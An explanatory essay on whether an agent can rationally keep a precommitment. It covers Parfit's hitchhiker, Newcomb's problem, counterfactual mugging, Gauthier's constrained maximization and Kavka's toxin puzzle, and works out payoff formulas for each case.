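# Can an agent be trusted to keep a precommitment when breaking it would pay a lot?

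## What is a precommitment, and why is it in doubt when it comes due?

A precommitment is a decision an agent makes now about what it will do later, and intends to keep even if it then prefers to do something else. People make precommitments when they swear off alcohol or make a promise to a stranger. Precommitments interest decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes, because the agent often gets the benefit before it has to keep the commitment. Once it has the benefit, it seems to have no reason left to follow through.

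The standard case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to town only if he will pay her $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. Nobody will enforce the payment, but she reads faces well enough to tell whether he will pay. If he would keep his money once he was safe, she sees this and drives on, and he dies even though he would gladly have paid $100 to live.

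### Parfit's traveller and the forum's

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) told a milder story, in which nobody dies. He imagined his own car breaking down at midnight in a desert with only one other driver around. He offers her "a great reward", of no stated size, which he can pay only when they reach his home. Suppose he is transparent, so a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. Suppose also that he is "never self-denying", which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows this about himself, so he knows that he would break the promise. Because he can't hide this, the driver knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert.

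Parfit was examining the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. The breakdown shows how that theory can be what he called indirectly self-defeating. Someone who always does what is best for himself may still fare worse than a trustworthy person would, because the harm comes from his being that sort of person rather than from anything he does. Parfit did not think this refuted the theory. Anyone who accepts it has every reason to become trustworthy, if he can.

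The thirst and the $100 come from *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made both parties perfectly selfish and perfectly rational, and he made the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions. The stakes are now life and death, and the driver detects a lie by skill instead of relying on the traveller to blush. Yudkowsky also had a different target, a formal rule of choice called causal decision theory, and he grouped the hitchhiker with other puzzles in which someone acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later gave the case numbers: a fare of $1,000, a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, and a death as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

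A little honesty would save the traveller in either story. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, accepts that you might keep your promise because you are honest, but asks whether you would survive as an ideally selfish agent following whatever rule of choice you think correct. This removes honesty from the case, so any fault must lie in the rule.

The traveller endorses the plan, in the sense that he agrees in the abstract that travellers who pay do better than travellers who don't, and in Yudkowsky's telling he wishes he could truthfully say yes. This doesn't help him, because the driver is interested in his disposition, which is what he would in fact do in each situation, whatever he says or believes about himself. The act of paying comes last and may never happen. If the driver's errors run in both directions, she leaves one reliable traveller in a hundred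 to die, although he would have paid her. A single payment also reveals little about a disposition, since a man who hands over $100 in town might have kept the money if he had owed $10,000.

Parfit thought that the traveller could not save himself by simply deciding, in the desert, to keep his promise. He argued that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, so a traveller who can decide to pay must already believe that he is not the never self-denying person in the story. This argument assumes accurate self-knowledge. A traveller who misjudged himself could sincerely decide to pay and then walk past the cash machine, but Parfit excludes this case by assuming that the traveller would hold that belief about himself only if it were true. Arbital's account uses much the same mechanism. The conclusion the traveller will reach in town determines both whether he pays and what he can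 honestly expect of himself beforehand, and that expectation shows on his face.

### Intentions, promises, threats and binding devices

Intention is the ordinary notion closest to precommitment. Someone who intends to go running tomorrow may drop the plan without fault if he wakes up with better things to do. A precommitment is supposed to survive exactly that change of preference. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that isolates the intention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The winner gets the money hours before the time for drinking and need not drink. Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the prize is hard to win because a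 person who is confident that he won't drink tomorrow cannot really intend to tonight. The billionaire rewards an intention, while the driver in the desert acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. In both cases, the agent faces the same obstacle, because he foresees that his reason for acting will be gone when the time comes.

A promise is made to another person, whereas someone who privately resolves to stop gambling has made a precommitment without promising anyone anything. A promise can also be made without a precommitment behind it. The forum traveller promises when he answers "Yes", but the driver tells him that he is lying. Promises also bring in morality, which makes the case a less clear test of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people favour paying partly because refusing would betray someone who has just saved your life.

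A threat can also be a precommitment, in this case to do harm. In another of Parfit's examples, an armed robber orders a householder to open the safe that holds his gold, and threatens him if he does not. The robber gains if the householder believes the threat. But if the householder still refuses, carrying out the threat may bring the robber no gold and a longer prison sentence. Like the fare, the threat comes due when the person who made it would rather not be bound by it.

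A binding device is anything outside the agent's will that removes the option of breaking the commitment or penalizes breaking it, such as a safe with a time lock or a contract with a penalty clause. The verb "precommit" is ambiguous because some writers use it to mean deciding firmly and others use it to mean removing the option. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives a clear example of removing the option, in a game where a player can commit to do task A or task B depending on which of two buttons the other player presses. After the press, only the promised task remains available, so there is no doubt about whether the player will comply.

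The hitchhiker has no such device. Removing the option of not paying would work, but he has no way to do that in the desert. He can firmly decide to pay, but in town he will have to decide again by the same rule of choice as before, and he will treat his earlier decision only as advice. This is why the common reply that a follower of any decision theory can just precommit to paying does not solve his problem.

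### Four theories and two rules of choice

Whether paying looks sensible depends on when the agent judges it. Decision theorists call a judgement ex ante if the agent makes it before learning which situation it is in, and ex post if it makes it afterwards. Being a payer is worth a great deal ex ante, in the desert, but paying is a loss ex post, in town. The temptation, written T, is the amount by which breaking the commitment beats keeping it ex post, or equivalently the local cost of keeping it. Here T is the fare.

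Temptation often involves a change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who plan to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each time they could put money aside, because a reward seems more valuable as it gets closer. An agent whose preferences never change can face the same problem. The hitchhiker values his life far above $1,000 both in the desert and in town, but once he is in town, his life no longer depends on paying.

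A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face, such as "if I reach town, pay; if nobody stops, keep walking". A predictor is someone who acts on a forecast of what the agent would do, and q is the predictor's accuracy. The driver is a predictor with q at 99%, but the problem would arise even if she were much less accurate. As Arbital points out, a fairly good reader of faces is enough, as long as the traveller values the resulting change in his odds of survival at more than the fare.

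Philosophers have mostly argued over two theories of how to choose. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* emphasizes that these probabilities depend on the act causally, not merely as evidence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the act that has the highest expected value when the agent treats the act as evidence about the world.

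Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and taking the open box adds $1,000. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000.

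Two newer theories came largely from outside academic philosophy. Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of a forum post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks what a decision-making program should output on a given input. Dai's answer is that the program should choose the output that does best across all the possible worlds it cares about, including those its input seems to exclude. In terms of policies, the agent follows the policy that was best in advance, even after learning that doing so will leave it worse off. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, has the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the mind of a driver who is working out what the agent will do.

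Two rules underlie the four theories. Let U be the value of the outcome to the agent, E the expected value, *a* an act, *x* everything the agent has observed so far, and π a policy.

Act rule: choose the *a* that maximises E[U | *a*, *x*].

Policy rule: choose the π that maximises E[U | π].

The bar means "given". CDT and EDT are both versions of the act rule, but they differ over how to read "given *a*". Under EDT, it means "on learning that I do *a*". Under CDT, it means "if something were to set my act to *a* and change nothing except the effects of that act", written do(*a*). The policy rule has no *x* in it, so the agent ranks policies as though it had not yet seen anything. Its acts can still depend on what it sees, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations.

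With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, and a driver who misjudges payers and refusers equally often, the two rules give opposite answers. Under the act rule the traveller refuses, because once in town, paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses nothing. The policy rule instead compares the expected losses of the two policies. A policy of paying carries a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of being left to die, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $10,990. A policy of refusing carries a 99% chance of being left to die and a 1% chance of a free ride, an expected loss of $990,000, so under the policy rule the traveller pays.

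### The verdicts in town

Suppose the traveller is standing in front of the cash machine. If he follows CDT, he reasons that nothing he does now can put him back in the desert, so he keeps the $1,000. If he follows EDT, he reasons that he already knows he is safe. By paying, he would learn nothing more about his survival, only that he is $1,000 poorer, so he keeps the money too. But neither traveller is likely to get this far. Each could foresee this reasoning from the desert, so neither could honestly say that he would pay, and the driver almost always leaves such people behind.

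EDT's failure may be surprising, since its followers do well in Newcomb's problem. They do well there because the second box is closed, so their choice is evidence about what it contains. In a variant with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million if she foresees that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Once the agent can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. They also argue that the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are the same problem, with the town in place of the visible million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the expected winnings at $11,000 for agents who take both boxes and $990,010 for agents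 bound to leave the $1,000. The difference of $979,010 supports the equivalence, since it is the same as the difference between refusing and paying in the desert.

Followers of UDT and FDT pay. The UDT traveller has already worked out that the best policy is to pay once he is in town, and seeing the town gives him no reason to reconsider. The FDT traveller reasons that his choice and the driver's forecast come from the same procedure. If that procedure had produced "refuse", the driver would have foreseen it and he would be dead.

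MacDermott and colleagues attribute this result to choosing among policies without conditioning on observations, rather than to FDT's unusual idea that a choice and a forecast of it move together. They sort theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and separately by whether the agent conditions on what it has observed, which gives six theories. With transparent boxes, agents take the $1,000 under the three theories that condition on observations and leave it under the other three. A causal decision theorist who chose among policies would therefore pay the driver. The functional idea matters in other problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma (where each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate) against an opponent running identical source code. There the FDT agent cooperates, but a causal decision theorist who chose among policies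 would still defect.

According to Arbital, however, an agent using timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, pays even without the updateless feature. The disagreement is about what the traveller holds fixed when he imagines refusing. If he holds fixed that he is in town, refusing saves him $1,000, but if he lets that fact vary with his choice, refusing means that he never left the desert. No agreed formal theory settles which he should do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a procedure giving an output that it logically cannot give, and they call this the main drawback of FDT. FDT is also disputed more generally. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal that rejected it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he thinks the account is wrong. The policy rule therefore gives a stronger case for paying than FDT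 does, since in the desert it doesn't require reasoning about logically impossible outputs.

A follower of CDT can accept nearly all of this. He would take a binding device if offered one in the desert, and he would rewrite his own decision-making if he could. He disagrees with the others only at the cash machine, where he sees no reason to hand over money for a rescue that has already happened. Some philosophers reply that an agent can carry out a plan simply because it adopted the plan, which they call resolute choice.

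The commitment raises three separate questions. The first is whether it is worth having, which depends on the stakes, the predictor's accuracy and how large T may grow. The second is whether keeping it is rational for someone who is already safe in town, even if it was worth having. The third is whether this particular agent will keep it, rational or not. The driver needs to settle only the third question before she opens the door.

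## Is the commitment still worth making as the cost of keeping it rises?

A commitment is worth making if, at the time of making it, a policy of keeping it has a higher expected value than a policy of breaking it. This is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer may change as the temptation T grows.

### The highest fare worth promising

Let V be what the traveller's life is worth to him in dollars, and count dying as zero. T is the fare and q is the driver's accuracy, and she again misjudges payers and refusers equally often. A traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability q and ends up with his life minus the fare, so his policy is worth q(V − T). A traveller who would refuse gets a lift only if the driver makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − q. He then keeps all his money, so his policy is worth (1 − q)V. Paying is the better policy when

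q(V − T) > (1 − q)V,

which simplifies to

T/V < (2q − 1)/q.

If the driver is right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.89, so the traveller does better as a payer for any fare up to 89% of what his life is worth to him. The limit falls to 0.33 at 60% accuracy and to 0.04 at 51%. If the driver merely guesses, the limit is zero, because the traveller's disposition then has no effect on whether she stops.

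With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the traveller gains by committing to pay any fare below about $989,900. Their fare is $1,000, so committing to pay it would be worthwhile even if the driver's predictions were only 50.03% accurate.

If the driver's two kinds of error are not equally common, the limit on T/V becomes 1 minus the ratio of the refuser's chance of a lift to the payer's. A suspicious driver who leaves half of all payers to die, but picks up only one refuser in a hundred, gives a limit of 0.98. A soft-hearted driver who picks up 99% of payers and half of all refusers gives a limit of 0.49. The suspicious driver gives the traveller a much lower chance of survival but a much stronger reason to be a payer.

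### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker gets a rescue for his money, but Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an agent who gets nothing for paying. Omega, an honest being that can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains these rules before asking for the money.

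Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov suggests that an agent who knew about the game in advance could bind himself by signing a contract with a third party under which he loses $1,000 if he fails to pay Omega. But in the story, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign one.

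One commenter under the post offered an everyday version. A company is selling lottery tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets remain. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most of those who replied thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob, and that nothing in the story makes his handing over any winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. In Nesov's version, the agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no neighbourly reason to pay.

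Now suppose that Omega can make mistakes. Let R be the reward, T the payment and q Omega's accuracy. A payer receives R on heads with probability q and hands over T on tails, so his policy is worth ½qR − ½T. A refuser receives R on heads only if Omega misjudges him, so his policy is worth ½(1 − q)R. Paying is the better policy when

T < (2q − 1)R.

| Omega's accuracy q | Highest payment worth committing to when R is $10,000 | Average advantage of paying over refusing when T is $100 |
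|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | $100 | $0 |
| 0.75 | $5,000 | $2,450 |
| 0.99 | $9,800 | $4,850 |

Paying Nesov's $100 therefore breaks even when the predictor is barely better than chance. The formula leaves out the coin's odds only because the coin is fair. For a coin that lands heads with probability h, the limit is h/(1 − h) times as large. If heads came up once in a hundred tosses and Omega never erred, the limit would be about $101, so a policy of paying $100 would still come out slightly ahead.

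This limit is the hitchhiker's limit without the q in the denominator. The hitchhiker pays only if the driver picks him up, and she picks up a payer with probability q. Nesov's agent pays whenever the coin lands tails, even if Omega would have predicted him wrongly on heads. When q is 0.99, the limit is 0.99 for the hitchhiker and 0.98 for Nesov's agent.

The resemblance goes further if the driver can err. A driver who never errs never brings a refuser to town, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a traveller to reach the cash machine and keep his money. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, another forum post, points out that even a tiny error rate removes this difficulty, because an agent who always refuses could then turn up in town, and we can ask what he would do there. By then, being a payer would help him no more than it helps Nesov's agent once the coin has landed tails.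 The post adds that agents may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one with a very low error rate. The ex ante arithmetic doesn't support a sharp break between them, since the hitchhiker's limit rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1 as the last 1% of error disappears. The hitchhiker's case still differs from that of Nesov's agent in that the traveller who pays has had his life saved.

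### Rivals and frauds

The limits above assume that the agent is right about which game it will face. Another commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise an Omega that never errs. Payers earn (1 − p)(R − T)/2 on average and refusers earn pR. With Nesov's stakes, paying is better as long as p is below 0.331. A later commenter ran the same calculation with a payment one tenth the size of the reward and got 9/29, or about 0.310. Once p reaches one third, committing to pay even a tiny amount is not worthwhile.

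Other commenters proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people. In another, Omega would have filled ten universes with everything humanity could wish for, and now asks the agent to destroy this one. One reply was that an agent who believes he has received such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have really received it.

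Suppose that a fraction g of such encounters are genuine, and that the rest are frauds or delusions in which the agent always faces the demand T and never had any prospect of the reward R. If the genuine Omega never errs, paying is the better policy when T/R is below g/(2 − g). For Nesov's $100 against $10,000, about 2% of encounters would need to be genuine. For one universe against ten, the figure is at least 18%, and no reasonable estimate comes near that. A larger demand can therefore make a commitment not worth having even if the promised reward grows with it, because the offer becomes harder to believe.

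### When the driver stops trusting

So far we have treated the driver as a fixed error rate, but in Arbital's version she gives the traveller a lift only if it is in her own interest. Suppose the trip costs her $20 and the fare is $100. She comes out ahead if the probability of payment is above 0.2, because her expected fare is then more than $20.

That probability is likely to fall as the temptation, T, grows. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone pays when T is zero, nobody pays when T is $1,000, and the share of payers falls in a straight line between the two. T can be larger than the $100 fare. If stopping at the cash machine would also make the traveller miss a flight worth $400 to him, T is $500, but the driver still receives only $100. At that level half of all travellers pay, so a driver who cannot tell which ones will pay expects $50 and clears $30. At $800 one traveller in five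 pays and she breaks even. Above $800 she stops for nobody, even though some travellers would still pay her, such as one in ten at $900.

Reading faces helps her to find him. Let r be the share of travellers who would pay. If she judges each type correctly with probability q, and stops only for travellers who look like payers, the probability that one of them really is a payer is

rq / (rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)).

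With q at 0.9, this stays above 0.2 as long as r is above about 0.027. In the illustration, trust now lasts until T reaches about $973 instead of $800. Beyond that point, even a traveller who looks honest gets no lift, because she has misjudged nearly all the travellers who look honest to her. He cannot make up for the other travellers' unreliability, even if his own disposition is perfect and his life is worth far more to him than the fare.

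The driver also has a reason not to charge too much. If T is simply the fare, and she cannot read faces, she expects to earn T(1 − T/1,000) − 20. Her expected profit peaks at $230 with a fare of $500. Above $500, raising the fare loses her more through broken promises than it brings in, and above about $980 she expects a loss. So she would ask for $500 even from a man willing to promise $900,000, because he would be unlikely to pay the larger sum.

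### Gauthier's condition for partly readable people

In the desert only the traveller can cheat, but the philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement* (1986), considered people who can cheat each other. He distinguished straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for themselves, from constrained maximizers, who are willing to hold back for the sake of a fair joint plan. Constrained maximizers cooperate with people they take to be constrained too, and treat everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. Gauthier argued that they can expect to do better than straightforward maximizers. He made the further claim that acts which follow from a rational disposition are themselves rational.

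Whether this pays depends on how well people can read each other. Caron (1993), in *Le rapport entre rationalité et moralité chez David Gauthier*, works through the derivation. When two people meet, each gets C if both cooperate and N if neither does. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets D and leaves his victim with 0, where D > C > N. The temptation T is D − C. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one exploits him undetected with probability e.

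Everyone can count on N. A constrained maximizer gains C − N when he meets and recognises one of his own kind, and loses N when someone exploits him, so he expects

N + rm(C − N) − (1 − r)eN.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting a constrained one, so he expects

N + re(D − N).

Setting the constrained maximizer's total above the straightforward maximizer's and dividing through by re(C − N) gives Gauthier's condition:

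m/e > (D − N)/(C − N) + (1 − r)N / (r(C − N)).

The left side measures readability as the ratio of mutual recognition to undetected exploitation. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what a cooperator gains. The second term reflects the danger of meeting cheats and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If N is 1, C is 2 and half the population is constrained, the right-hand side equals D. When exploiting a cooperator yields 3, constrained maximizers must therefore recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers exploit them. When it yields 30, they must do so more than thirty times as often. Even if they always recognised each other, the commitment would then be worth making only if they were exploited in fewer than one in thirty of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, compared with fewer than one in three when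 exploitation yields 3.

In Gauthier's own example, D is 1, C is about two thirds and N is about one third, so the required ratio is 3. Caron objects that Gauthier gives no reason to think this example is typical. He suggests that if only the benefits of cooperation secured bank deposits, a few bankers might take the money and retire in comfort. He also gives a prisoner's dilemma in which both prisoners value their freedom highly and even a short sentence is bad. There D is 1, C is 0.4 and N is 0.2, which raises the required ratio to 5. People who manage to cooperate two times in three could tolerate being exploited about two times in nine under Gauthier's numbers, but only two times in fifteen under Caron's.

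The model also omits some mistakes. A constrained maximizer may take a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator while the straightforward maximizer takes him for another straightforward maximizer. The constrained maximizer still loses, because a straightforward maximizer who expects no cooperation won't cooperate either. Two constrained maximizers can also misread each other, so that one exploits the other by accident. Caron thinks these errors probably make the constrained disposition less attractive overall. Mistakes about straightforward maximizers clearly do, but the effect of accidental exploitation is less clear, because a constrained maximizer should benefit from it as often as he suffers from it, and the benefit grows with D.

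Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) includes accidental exploitation in the model and still finds the argument defective. Franssen suggests that the argument may apply only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The derivation does hold r, the constrained share of the population, fixed while one person chooses his disposition, but if everyone is choosing, r depends on their choices. With N at 1 and C at 2 again, and an achievable m/e ratio of 4, being constrained is worthwhile at D = 3 only if more than a third of the population is already constrained. At D = 4.5, more than two thirds must be. Once D reaches 5, being constrained is not worthwhile even if everyone else is constrained. A rising temptation can therefore end cooperation in a population that used to sustain it.

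The ratio m/e may also not stay at 4. Caron points out that people can read each other's dispositions only through a shared system of signs, in speech or behaviour, and he argues that skill with these signs eventually gives a person reason to drop the constrained disposition. Someone who has mastered the signs of trustworthiness can presumably also fake them. The reward for faking them grows with D, so e may rise as D grows, whereas the condition requires it to fall.

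### Costs and windfalls

A high enough fare makes the hitchhiker's commitment not worth making, however accurate the driver is. If his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, he never gains by committing to pay $1,200,000, because the fare comes out of what the commitment gains him. But if the people in Gauthier's account could read each other perfectly, e would be zero and no value of D would make cheating the better disposition, because a recognisable cheat never gets the chance to collect the proceeds.

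The hitchhiker can face a windfall too. Suppose an enemy of the driver is waiting in town and will give the hitchhiker W dollars if he does not pay the driver her $1,000. T is now W plus $1,000. If the driver is still 99% accurate, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. Refusing is worth 0.01 × ($1,000,000 + W), because only one refuser in a hundred reaches town to collect. Paying remains better until W reaches about $97.9 million, nearly a hundred times what his life is worth to him. If the driver is 90% accurate, paying remains better until W reaches about $8 million.

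An agent could also commit himself only up to a limit, such as any fare below $500,000. If others can see exactly where his limit is, he should make an exception for every temptation above the break-even point, since these exceptions lose him nothing in other situations. But others may be able to tell only whether he is trustworthy in general. Caron notes that Gauthier's agent chooses his disposition before he faces any particular situation, so the payoffs in the formula must represent all the situations he will meet. Suppose that D is 3 in nine meetings out of ten and 30 in the tenth, with the other numbers as before. The average is 5.7, so a constrained disposition with no exceptions is worth having if m/e is 6, although the tenth meeting alone would require a ratio of 30.

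All of this assumes that the agent knew in advance how large T might be, which leaves out costs that nobody foresaw. A large temptation makes some commitments not worth making, but not all. If the fare is $1,200,000, the commitment was never worth making, because refusing is the better policy even in the desert. Followers of UDT and CDT would both refuse, and the traveller has no conflict to resolve in town. If the fare is $1,000 and the driver's enemy offers $50 million, the commitment is still worth making. In the desert, being a payer is worth $479,010 more to the traveller than being a refuser, even though paying in town costs him $50,001,000.

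## Is it rational to carry out a plan that it was rational to adopt?

The traveller has reached town, and the driver's enemy has offered him $50 million to keep his fare. He can admit that he was right to become a payer and still ask why that should matter now. One reply is a short argument:

1. It was rational for him to acquire the disposition to pay.
2. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
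3. Therefore it is rational for him to pay.

The calculation in the desert case supports the first premise, and a follower of CDT can accept it. The dispute is about the second premise, which links dispositions to acts. Gauthier defended it in *Morals by agreement*, and Parfit attacked it more than once.

### The linking premise

Gauthier accepted that a rational person maximizes her own expected utility, but he applied this standard to dispositions rather than to single acts. He thought constrained maximizers met this standard because others make agreements with them that they would not make with a straightforward maximizer.

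Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reconstructs Gauthier's original argument. It starts from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. According to the argument, people who accept Gauthier's theory instead will fare better, so it is rational to switch by the self-interest theory's own standard. Gauthier concluded that his theory was the true one. Shelly Kagan objected that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations about what to believe don't matter.

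Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the self-interest theory, but Parfit thinks the argument still has a gap, because a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that only people called Bertie who are wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be worth having but still false.

Parfit thinks a person can have good reason to give himself a disposition but no good reason to act on it. His main example is again the armed robber, who threatens to kill the householder's children. The householder takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless and gets ready to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but while he is insane, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince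 the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. In this version the mad acts only do harm, but they still come from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. If the linking premise is true, they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

Gauthier also argued, in writing about nuclear deterrence, that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that a useful policy needs only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. In the desert, for instance, the driver stops because of what she sees in the traveller's face, and his later payment doesn't cause her to stop. This is true, but the driver reads him so accurately that he can hardly have the intention or disposition without later paying.

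The linking premise also doesn't specify when the disposition has to be good for the agent. Parfit illustrates the problem with two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by threatening him with a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the bully carelessly threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, so the victim should refuse and die. He later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition improved his life on the whole. Parfit replies that the disposition may have saved the victim's life last year, in which case the revised premise still implies that he should refuse and die, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

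A third version avoids this result by counting it as rational to act on a disposition only if having it is still good for the agent when he acts. The victim can now rationally hand over the coconut, but the traveller can also rationally keep his money, because being disposed to pay helped him in the desert and no longer helps him in town. Parfit's challenge to Gauthier is therefore that any version of the premise weak enough to let the victim hand over the coconut is too weak to support keeping a promise that one could safely break.

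### The toxin puzzle

The argument so far has assumed that the agent can acquire the disposition. Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) puts this in doubt. In the puzzle, a billionaire pays the agent a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. Kavka ruled out using a hypnotist or placing side bets that would make drinking worthwhile, so the agent has to form the intention in the ordinary way, by thinking about whether to drink.

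If he thinks clearly, he expects not to drink, so he cannot intend to. The million gives him an excellent reason to want the intention but no reason to drink. Apparently a person can form an intention only by finding reasons for the act, however much the intention itself would pay.

A less clear-headed person may find it easier to intend to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he might indulge a superstitious fear of being jinxed if he took the million and then skipped the toxin. He would then expect to drink it, so he could intend to. But he could not plan to use this method, because it works only if he doesn't examine the fear too closely.

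Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen think that a clear-headed agent can win the money too. In their view, someone who was right to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to drink, and because he knows this, he can sincerely intend to. He then gets the million and is ill for a day. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers find it completely counterintuitive that drinking could be rational, and they see this as an objection to the theory.

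Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that the puzzle poses no problem for an agent who always chooses the best available act. Such an agent should form the intention before midnight, if he can, and drop it afterwards. No other way of choosing does better, because the billionaire doesn't care whether he drinks in the afternoon. If the billionaire instead paid people he predicted would drink, an agent who was going to drop the intention would probably not get the million. Greene thinks the hitchhiker's driver makes this second kind of prediction, so she would drive on if she expected the traveller to change his mind, however sincere he was.

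Greene is right that the cases differ, but only someone who doesn't foresee following his advice can follow it. If a man knows at midnight that he will change his mind in the morning, he doesn't intend at midnight to drink the toxin. Someone who knows himself well therefore can't win the billionaire's million by following Greene's advice, though someone who wrongly expects to drink the toxin may collect the money and then pour the toxin away.

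A binding device would help more with the driver than with the billionaire. If the traveller could bind himself to pay, he would get his lift. But as McClennen pointed out against Kavka, an agent who binds himself at midnight to drink the toxin ensures only that he will drink it, not that he intends to.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) returned to the problem with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first if she expects the farmer to help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. The farmer doesn't care about her, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter to him.

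Suppose the neighbour's help is worth 10 to the farmer, returning it costs him 4, and he can pay a lawyer 1 to draw up an enforceable contract. He chooses now and may choose again after the neighbour has helped him.

| The farmer's choice now | His choice after the neighbour has helped | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest alone | None | 0 |
| Pay for a contract | None, since he has to help | 5 |
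| Give his word | Help her | 6 |
| Give his word | Leave for Florida | 10 |

Sophisticated choice means planning only what one predicts one's later self will be willing to do. A sophisticated farmer first considers what he would do once his neighbour had helped him. Leaving would then be worth 10 and helping her would be worth 6, so he would leave. His neighbour can see this, and would stay at home if he gave his word. Giving his word is therefore worth 0, so he pays the lawyer and ends up with 5. If there is no lawyer, he harvests alone.

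McClennen described the alternative, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The resolute farmer looks for the best plan he could follow from start to finish. He cannot get the 10, because his neighbour will not help someone who is going to leave. His best remaining plan is to give his word and keep it. He adopts this plan, carries it out because he adopted it, and ends up with 6.

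Sophisticated choice makes sense for people who cannot rely on themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. The best plan would be to go and not drink, but if she is right about herself, she should stay at home. McClennen's theory would be useless to her unless she could keep a resolution, and whether she could is a question about her psychology rather than about what is rational.

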